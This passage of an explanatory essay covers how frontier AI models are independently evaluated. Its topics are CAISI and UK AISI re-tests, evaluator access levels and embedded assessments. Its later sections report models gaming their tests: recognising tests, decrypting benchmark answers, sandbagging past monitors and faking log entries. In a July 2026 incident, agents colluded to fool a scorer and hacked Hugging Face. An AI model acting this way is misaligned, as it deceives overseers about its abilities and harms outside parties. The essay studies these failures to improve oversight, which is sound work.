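Testers often get little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

UK AISI publishes many of its results, which until 2026 covered only US models. CAISI's detailed public reports mainly cover Chinese models, which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop issuing public reports while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI published two more reports in July, but by November it had stopped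 publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### DeepSeek's model on other people's tests

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 as an open-weight model, so CAISI could download and test it without anyone's permission. According to DeepSeek's own results, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

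These are some of CAISI's scores, as percentages:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Science olympiad and research problems (FrontierScience) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
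| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | 63 | 79 |

On the first four tests, DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.6 are close, and each leads on two. On the last three, which DeepSeek's report did not include, DeepSeek's model trails by 14 to 17 points.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's work, by rerunning its tests, and an open-ended assessment, in which outsiders choose their own methods. CAISI did some of each. It first reproduced DeepSeek's score on the graduate-level science questions to make sure it was running the model correctly. It then ran tests of its own choosing, and only these cast doubt on the conclusion DeepSeek had drawn from its scores.

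Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the choice of test. This may be partly because a model can learn published questions, or close copies of them, during training. The rewriting test and the visual puzzles are not public. But DeepSeek's model also did badly on CAISI's hacking puzzles, which CAISI describes as public, so familiarity with the questions probably isn't the whole explanation. Some of the older tests are also too easy to separate strong models, nearly all of which score above 90%.

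Elicitation may also account for some of the gap. Reproducing a score on written questions shows that the model is running properly, but it is weak evidence about the software that lets a model use tools over many steps. CAISI used the same simple software for every model, with a budget of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for the rewriting and hacking tests and 500,000 for the bug-fixing test. It gave less weight to the tokens a model read than to those it wrote. CAISI acknowledges that its bug-fixing scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, software and budgets. These factors can't explain why DeepSeek's model was 17 points behind on the visual puzzles, which involve no long task.

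CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. But CAISI chose the tests itself, and it works for a government that wants American AI to stay ahead. A Chinese developer might reasonably ask to see the secret test, but publishing it would let every developer train for it. Barr makes the same objection to publishing the Fed's models.

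### One number for many abilities

To turn these scores into a lag of eight months, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek's model scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, the method predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

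This is a sensible way to compare models that have taken different tests. But it assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models, which is doubtful for a model that scores higher than Opus 4.6 in mathematics but lower in hacking. CAISI also gives equal weight to five subjects, only one of which is hacking, so a regulator making a decision about cyber attacks would do better to look at the hacking scores than at the average. CAISI calculated a separate cyber figure in its next report.

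### Z.ai's model and the sensitivity of a score

Another Chinese company, Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Z.ai said the model's coding performance was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when each used a similar number of tokens. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, compares the company's claims with CAISI's own results.

Z.ai had also called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-weight model for coding, and CAISI agreed that it probably was. CAISI's results gave less support to the comparison with the Claude models. On CAISI's secret rewriting test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Opus 4.6. It was also 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public bug-fixing test. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, but those were for science and mathematics, so CAISI could have missed a fault in its set-up for coding.

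Small choices about elicitation changed the results. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a statement of confidence. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have reported the lower scores and might have accused Z.ai of exaggerating.

Z.ai published no cyber results, so CAISI produced its own estimate. It used ExploitBench, a public test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the fix for the flaw, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of 16 stages, from crashing the program to taking control of it. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 38.1% for Opus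 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In a separate check on ten of the tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused, so refusals probably don't explain its lower score.

Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same test without explaining the change. The first figure had a standard error of 0.9 points, so the difference could be chance, or somebody may have altered the set-up. A difference this small would rarely matter, but a regulator with a limit of 23% would have passed the model on 8 July and failed it on 23 July.

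DeepSeek and Z.ai were both selling their models and high scores help sales, whereas a developer whose model is approaching a danger threshold would prefer a low score. These re-tests show that developers' choice of tests can make a model look more capable than it is, but they are poor evidence on whether developers understate dangerous capabilities. A better check would compare an official score with the developer's score on the same biological or cyber test, using the same model and budget, but few such pairs of scores seem to be public.

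### Ten attempts at a simulated network

UK AISI's best-known cyber test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

UK AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The developer had continued training the model under the same name, so an estimate for the earlier version no longer applied.

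Ten attempts are too few to measure this improvement well. If the two versions were equally good, the nine successes would still split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time by chance. The newer version also completed a second, harder network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that network before.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is more informative because it includes the failed attempts too.

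UK AISI found that even the best models were still improving as they used more tokens, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A test limited to 100 million tokens therefore doesn't show the most that an attacker with a larger budget could achieve. But the test is too easy in other ways, because the network has no defenders, nothing happens when the attacker sets off an alarm, and the designers made sure that a way in exists.

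### What a second team would need

CAISI measured how well models performed but did not recalculate a developer's whole worst case. To do that, a second team would have to repeat the developer's search for the most dangerous behaviour, which would require much more than permission to send the model questions. Charnock and colleagues divide the team's needs into access to the model, information about it and time.

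Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With "black-box" access, they send questions and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. They may also get versions without safety training. "Grey-box" access also lets them train the model further on their own data and see some of its internal numbers. With "white-box" access, they can inspect and change the model's internal workings and train it towards any goal they choose.

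A model's internal numbers can help an evaluator detect rare dangerous answers. If a model gives a dangerous short answer to a question 2% of the time, an evaluator who asks the question 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing that answer. With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and so find the 2% even if the answer never appears. This works less well for a long laboratory plan, because a model could word it in millions of ways.

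Further training probably matters more. Most of what OpenAI learned about gpt-oss came from retraining it, and a black-box evaluator can't do that. Only the developer of a closed model can grant the access needed to retrain it. Charnock and colleagues believe no developer has yet given outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model.

A second team re-testing a model benefits from knowing what the model was trained on, which tools it will have, how the developer ran its own tests and which safeguards the developer uses. The developer can disclose each of these in more or less detail. Disclosure about its own tests can range from a yes-or-no assurance to a complete set of internal reports and transcripts. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a yes-or-no assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A second team needs something close to the complete set,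 because without the transcripts it can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a badly run test.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | Minimal, with more on safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| 2 | Grey-box, including further training | Substantial | At least 20 working days |
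| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 working days |

A re-test like CAISI's needs only level 1 access. Repeating a study like OpenAI's on gpt-oss needs at least level 2, and some of the information from level 3. Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide level 2 today. More of one kind of access usually can't make up for a lack of another. For example, a team with only four days can't make much use of a thousand pages of documents.

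Deeper access creates risks for the developer. An evaluator could work out details of a model's design from its internal numbers, or misuse a version with no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting and recording what evaluators do, and signing legal agreements with them. This seems right for most evaluations, though the risk grows with the number of evaluators.

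The access levels describe what evaluators receive. Brundage and colleagues separately define four assurance levels for how confident an outsider can be in the evaluators' conclusions. They range from relying heavily on the company's word to ruling out serious deception. At level 1, which is today's best practice, auditors can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

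On this scale, a team with white-box access to a model could still provide weak assurance, because it might be unable to tell whether the company actually used that model. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. The April result, for example, would have lapsed when the newer version of Mythos Preview appeared.

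### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work at the developer's offices with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as its employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) argues for this approach. METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, and METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. Since then, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have committed their companies to hosting such assessments, and Amodei has promised a continuing arrangement. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

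Charnock and colleagues see deeper access with better security as the main benefit of evaluating a model on the developer's premises. A remote evaluator needs passwords and an internet connection, which a thief could use to reach the model. An evaluator in a locked room can work on the company's own computers without taking anything away. The European Central Bank's inspectors already work in lockable offices at the banks they examine, with permission to read the relevant systems but not change them.

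Evaluators on site can also study risks that depend on how a company uses AI internally, which a copy of the model would not reveal. If a result looks odd, they can ask the engineer who produced it. They may find weaknesses before any harm occurs, and if something does go wrong, they already know the systems and have the legal agreements in place.

All this could improve the checking of a worst-case estimate, although the September paper focuses on how companies use and supervise their own models. Anthropic's February risk report left out the 50,000 contractors who had access without the usual biological filters. Someone who could read the company's internal records and talk to the people who ran the contractors' platforms would have had a much better chance of noticing the omission.

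Developers worry that evaluators will learn commercial secrets, including by overhearing them. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, separate workspaces and a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor. They point out that an evaluator bound by a waiting period could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

Developers may also fear embarrassing findings and lawsuits. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and a court could also order the disclosure of an evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since an assessment that could never produce embarrassing findings would reassure nobody.

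One of their suggestions for reducing the risk is that a contract could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings are published. This goes too far, because developers would have an incentive to withdraw whenever the findings were unfavourable, and the public would see only the favourable reports.

The main recommendations are stricter. Evaluators would work continuously, publish a detailed report at least quarterly and control its wording. The developer could remove sensitive information but not criticism, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the removals affected the conclusions. If the developer refused a request for information, it would have to tell the evaluators why. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, then to the government if that failed.

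*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, states an objection in its title and discusses how to make the results of these assessments useful. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's safety tests have a serious fault. Evaluators spend three months inside the company and find nothing. If their methods would have caught the fault 90% of the time, the reader should now put the chance at about 9%. If their methods would have caught it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%, even though the evaluators had the same access.

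Embedded evaluators therefore need to report what they looked for and how likely they were to find it. They could measure that likelihood by having a few employees plant harmless faults in the test records and counting how many the evaluators catch. This would cost little and tell readers far more than a list of the systems the evaluators could access.

### Money, people, secrecy and permission

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. A full repeat of OpenAI's gpt-oss study could cost millions of dollars, so CAISI could afford only a few a year even if it did nothing else. Its leadership has also been unstable. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department in August that one head had lasted four days and the next had lasted three months. In November the head of NIST, CAISI's parent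 agency, was still running both.

Private evaluators are scarce too. Charnock and colleagues expect that embedded assessments will at first draw people away from testing models before release. They hope growing demand will increase the supply of evaluators, which is plausible but will take time. CAISI and UK AISI can't fix the shortage by hiring from each other.

Pay makes recruitment harder because the people best qualified to test a leading model can usually earn more by building one, and they often own shares in a developer. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, who was director for four days, had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. White House officials were reportedly uneasy about his ties to Anthropic. A government that wants experts with no connection to any leading developer will have few candidates, and most of them will lack recent experience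 building such models.

The computing power for a re-test costs relatively little. DeepSeek charged at most $3.48 per million tokens for V4 Pro. At that price, ten attempts at The Last Ones, each using the full 100 million tokens, would cost no more than $3,480. The same attempts with a model twenty times as expensive would cost less than $70,000, and a developer can provide free access. Building tests that models haven't seen and retraining models to find their limits cost more.

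Government testers have an advantage in their access to secret information. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. These experts may know which steps in making a weapon are difficult, while a private evaluator can only guess. BOEM has a similar advantage over oil companies because it can see data from all their wells. But outsiders can't check a conclusion that rests on classified facts, and a developer may have to accept that its model is dangerous without learning exactly why.

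Confidentiality extends beyond weapons. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. The public therefore can't tell what access developers have promised or what happens when a test goes badly.

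Results are also sometimes delayed for reasons other than security. The former official in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to decide what to do with them.

Release schedules limit what testers can do even when everyone cooperates. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 just a week after its release. But they ran few tests, partly because of how the developer was hosting the model, and based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. More time before release would allow better tests, but the developer may keep changing the model during testing. A sensible compromise is to run the long tests on an early version and repeat the most important ones on the final version.

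Finally, evaluators of closed models depend on the developer's goodwill. CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, and the Associated Press notes that companies can limit private evaluators' access or stop using those evaluators altogether. An evaluator who expects to need access again has a reason to soften bad findings. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission once it is public, but by then a bad result can't prevent its release.

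## AI models that recognise or act on their tests

An outside evaluator with enough access, money and time can still get the wrong answer if the model behaves differently during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (models working on their own with tools such as a command line) attacked another company's computers, apparently to find out how a test was scored.

### Four ways a fixed test loses its value

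The most familiar problem is leakage, in which a model learns a test's published answers during training. Developers can also tune a model to a test by training it on similar tasks or choosing the version that scores best. Neither problem requires intent on the model's part, and an honest developer can cause either by accident.

A model may recognise a test because tests tend to have tidier instructions than ordinary use, and files that contain exactly what the task needs. Recognising these signs is a skill like spotting junk mail, and needs no intention. The model's response is harder to classify, because training might teach it to be careful whenever a task looks graded, without any plan to mislead anyone. The regulator gets a wrong score whether or not the model has such a plan.

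Finally, a model may act on the test itself, by looking for the answers or interfering with the program that marks them. This takes purposeful behaviour, although the purpose may only be to score well. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a benchmark called BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. The model noticed that a question was oddly specific, guessed that it came from a benchmark, worked out which one, then found and decrypted the answers, according to The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions*. Removing leaked answers from the training data would not have prevented this, because the model found them during the test.

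Leaks, tuning and stolen answers usually raise a model's score. A higher score makes a product look better than it is, but in an estimate of dangerous capability it overstates the risk, which is the safer error. A model that recognises a test can score either higher or lower than it otherwise would, and the low score is the greater concern for a regulator because it understates the risk.

### How often models recognise a test

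Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking the model, by reading its written reasoning or by examining its internal activity. These methods can give very different rates.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether a user or a grader would receive the output, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Given one randomly chosen record of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would give the test the higher score about 89% of the time. The figure was 76% for the weakest models, and guessing would give 50%. In each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

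Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to spot tests when asked as an upper limit on what it notices unprompted, since a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. But the method relies on honest answers, and a model that hid its other abilities could hide this one too. The result also depends on which model's conversations are used to represent real use. All the models judged Claude's conversations more natural than other models', and which model produced a conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores.

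Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives a lower limit on how often it notices one, because it may notice without writing it down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made this count for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic also has an AI investigator examine a model's internal activity during a test, and a second AI model scores the signs of awareness from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a score of 6 or more means the awareness seems to have affected something the model did. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, gives a figure for Mythos Preview.

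| Model | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, during training | Mentions in its reasoning | rose from 20% to 80% |
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | Mentions in its reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | Mentions in its reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Mentions in its reasoning | 50.6% |
| Mythos Preview | Signs in its internal activity | about 29% |
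| Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 43% |

The rates come from different tests, so only some rows are comparable. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting that gave Astra's 41.1%, and Anthropic's scores for three models from shortly before Mythos 5.2 were between 32% and 36%. Both comparisons suggest that awareness is rising. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

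### What changes when awareness changes

A model that recognises a test but behaves as usual does not distort the result. Anthropic found significantly more test awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but only modest effects on its behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic published the rate of awareness without estimating how much it changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

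Anthropic tried suppressing Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested by damping the patterns of internal activity associated with that awareness. The model then cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. It still misbehaved less than two older models whose awareness Anthropic had not suppressed. Ordinary tests had therefore probably made Mythos Preview look somewhat harder to misuse than it was.

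peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did the opposite and added one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 had cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and did so in 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the figures come from a single task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a correction worked out for one version of a model could be badly wrong for the next.

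Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test runs, but many misunderstood its purpose. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material.

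The study covered only six models, and its test and real cases were approximately matched, but it weakens the assumption that models behave best when tested. The models also identified 5% to 23% of real cases as possible tests, so a model that is careless in suspected tests could also be careless with someone's real files.

### When evaluators declined to conclude

In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment, good or bad, because it had only three days for testing and the model often mentioned that it was in a test. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Apollo had also been unable to produce meaningful results for Claude Opus 4.6, for the same reason.

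In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to report full results from three scenarios that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody, because the model kept recognising them as tests. The company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

These decisions were honest, but they had no particular consequences. OpenAI published Apollo's verdict on the day it released Astra. By contrast, when Volkswagen couldn't explain its cars' odd test results, regulators refused to certify the next year's models.

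### Experiments on sandbagging

Most measurements of whether AI models recognise that they are being tested come from tests of conduct, such as whether a model lies or breaks rules. Worst-case estimates depend more on tests of ability, where the main worry is that a model will deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging.

In 2024 Apollo gave several models an arithmetic test and access to a document saying that developers would remove a model's arithmetic skills if it scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide their knowledge of dangerous subjects unless the question included a password. The models also hid this knowledge on a test that the researchers had left out of the training.

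In 2025, UK AISI and its research partners ran a game to test whether sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could be detected. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team couldn't do so reliably, partly because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration consistently restored their full performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

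In all these experiments, researchers trained the models to underperform or gave them a reason to. The results show that sandbagging is possible and can be hard to detect, but there is little evidence that models do it unprompted in real capability tests. Training usually rewards high scores, so for now cheating to raise a score is better documented.

Anthropic has looked for sandbagging in its own tests of dangerous capabilities. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* recounts that another model graded 1,000 transcripts from versions of Claude Opus 4.6, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging. Finding no cases in 1,000 puts the rate below about 0.3%, but only for sandbagging that the grader would notice. If the grader noticed only one case in ten, the limit would be about 3%. According to the same source, Anthropic thought that subtle, unspoken sandbagging "could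 easily go undetected".

OpenAI reports that Astra can underperform on request without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. In its biological tests, the company counts open refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper bound, according to its explanation quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*. This is a sensible way to handle refusals, but it doesn't correct for deliberate wrong answers, which look like any other wrong answers.

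### Fifty-nine failures

Some invented figures show how much recognition could distort an estimate. A model succeeds at a dangerous task 30% of the time in real use. It recognises 90% of tests and then always fails. In the remaining tests it behaves normally, so its success rate under test is

$$0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$$

Suppose the developer makes 59 attempts, the number that reactor engineers use to get a 95% bound. The chance that none succeeds is

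$$0.97^{59} \approx 0.17$$

If that happens, the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/59} \approx 0.05$$

The developer reports that the model succeeds at most about 5% of the time. The real rate is six times as high.

The 5% figure is a valid limit on how often the model succeeds in tests of this kind, but the regulator wants to know how often it would succeed outside them. A thousand attempts would produce about 30 successes and narrow the range to roughly 2% to 4%, but the estimate would be just as wrong about the model's success rate outside the tests.

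A regulator that repeats the test with its own staff and computers will get the same error, because the model recognises the regulator's test just as often. The regulator has an 83% chance of seeing at least one success in 59 attempts, and might then conclude that the developer had been careless or unlucky. But its estimate would still average 3%. The EPA had the same problem when it repeated the published driving cycle on Volkswagen's cars.

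The example also assumes that the model recognises or misses the test independently on each attempt. Recognition may instead depend on something fixed in the task, such as a company's implausible name. If the regulator picked one task at random and tried it 59 times, there would then be a 90% chance that the model recognises that task, in which case all 59 attempts would fail.

A tester could discard the attempts in which the model recognised the test. On average, about six of the 59 would remain, and no successes in six attempts gives an upper bound of about 39%. That is consistent with the true 30%, but too loose to be much use. Lowering the bound to 5% again would take about 590 attempts. The tester would also have to know which attempts to discard, including those where the model noticed the test and didn't mention it.

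### The test that became an attack

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the tens of thousands of agents in the test isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research.

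The benchmark had a serious fault. Its creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and many of the agents that began looking for others had such tasks.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work too, and to fail them if they had got the codes in the wrong way. Much of what they did next was an effort to fool that check. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly a search for clues about how the scorer worked, and less an attempt to steal answers. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway to help the shared project.

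Hundreds of the agents attacked a real company because of that check, which OpenAI had never switched on. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have submitted the codes and passed.

The way testers look for a worst case contributed to this. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, as developers often do for such tests. Unlike a simulated reactor accident, which can't release radiation, a test of hacking involves real hacking. The harder testers try to bring out a model's full ability, the more damage a failure of containment can do. OpenAI didn't know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

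Testing products just before their release would have missed this hazard. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar escapes during testing, and that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers.

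### What the investigators could establish

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so they couldn't rerun the episode with clearer instructions or only solvable tasks, for example. OpenAI limited them to seven questions and to events up to 13 July. It later reported that agents had gone on to compromise parts of its own infrastructure, which the investigators were not allowed to examine.

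Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Nobody could read that much in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. These agents wrote over a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to side with the agents they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The agents doing the analysis also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The researchers noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

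At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed an interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials. Even so, an evaluator who relies on a log of a model's actions may in future have to show that the model couldn't have edited it.

The counts of agents and messages seem fairly reliable. The investigators took 100 random messages, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. The account of the agents' motives is weaker, because it relies on their written reasoning and on excerpts that other AI agents selected.

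Commenters on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that an investigation on OpenAI's terms could not be called independent. The company could remove non-public information and could decline to invite anyone next time. The investigators reported that the removals didn't matter to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admitted making some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies. That influence on the editing is a real weakness, but an outside account with declared limits is still much better than OpenAI's version alone.

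### New and varied tests

Unseen tests work well against leakage and tuning, as CAISI's secret tests of DeepSeek's model suggested. Varying the tests also shows how widely a result holds. After the July incident, OpenAI planted a forbidden but tempting target in some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55% of attempts, and Astra never did.

UK AISI then put Astra in a different simulated hacking test, in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 attempts, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's result might have thought the problem was solved.

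Models can still recognise new tests as tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions the clean result on the planted target partly because of this evaluation awareness. UK AISI's result may instead overstate the risk, since Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and may have attacked only because it thought nobody would be hurt. This is not very reassuring, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then went beyond their instructions.

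### Realistic settings

Testers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its programming tool, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each complete it with simulated tools. Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of cases, far less often than in Apollo's tests. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

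Serious misbehaviour occurred in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Excluding cases in which either model showed signs of awareness that it was being tested hardly changed the comparison. The large sample was necessary because serious misbehaviour occurred in only about 1 in 1,600 of Astra's runs. At that rate, a test with 100 tasks would find none 94% of the time.

But employees don't ask a programming tool to help them make a biological weapon, so this method provides little evidence about the most dangerous abilities. An outside regulator would also need access to the developer's private conversations. The tests also become less convincing to newer models, since OpenAI finds that each generation gets better at noticing inconsistencies in simulated tools. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic suspects models may already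 recognise tests more consistently than researchers think.

### Further training

Further training has the best record of uncovering hidden abilities. It restored full performance in UK AISI's game and brought out biological knowledge that OpenAI's gpt-oss had refused to provide. A regulator could require it for any model judged safe mainly because of a low score.

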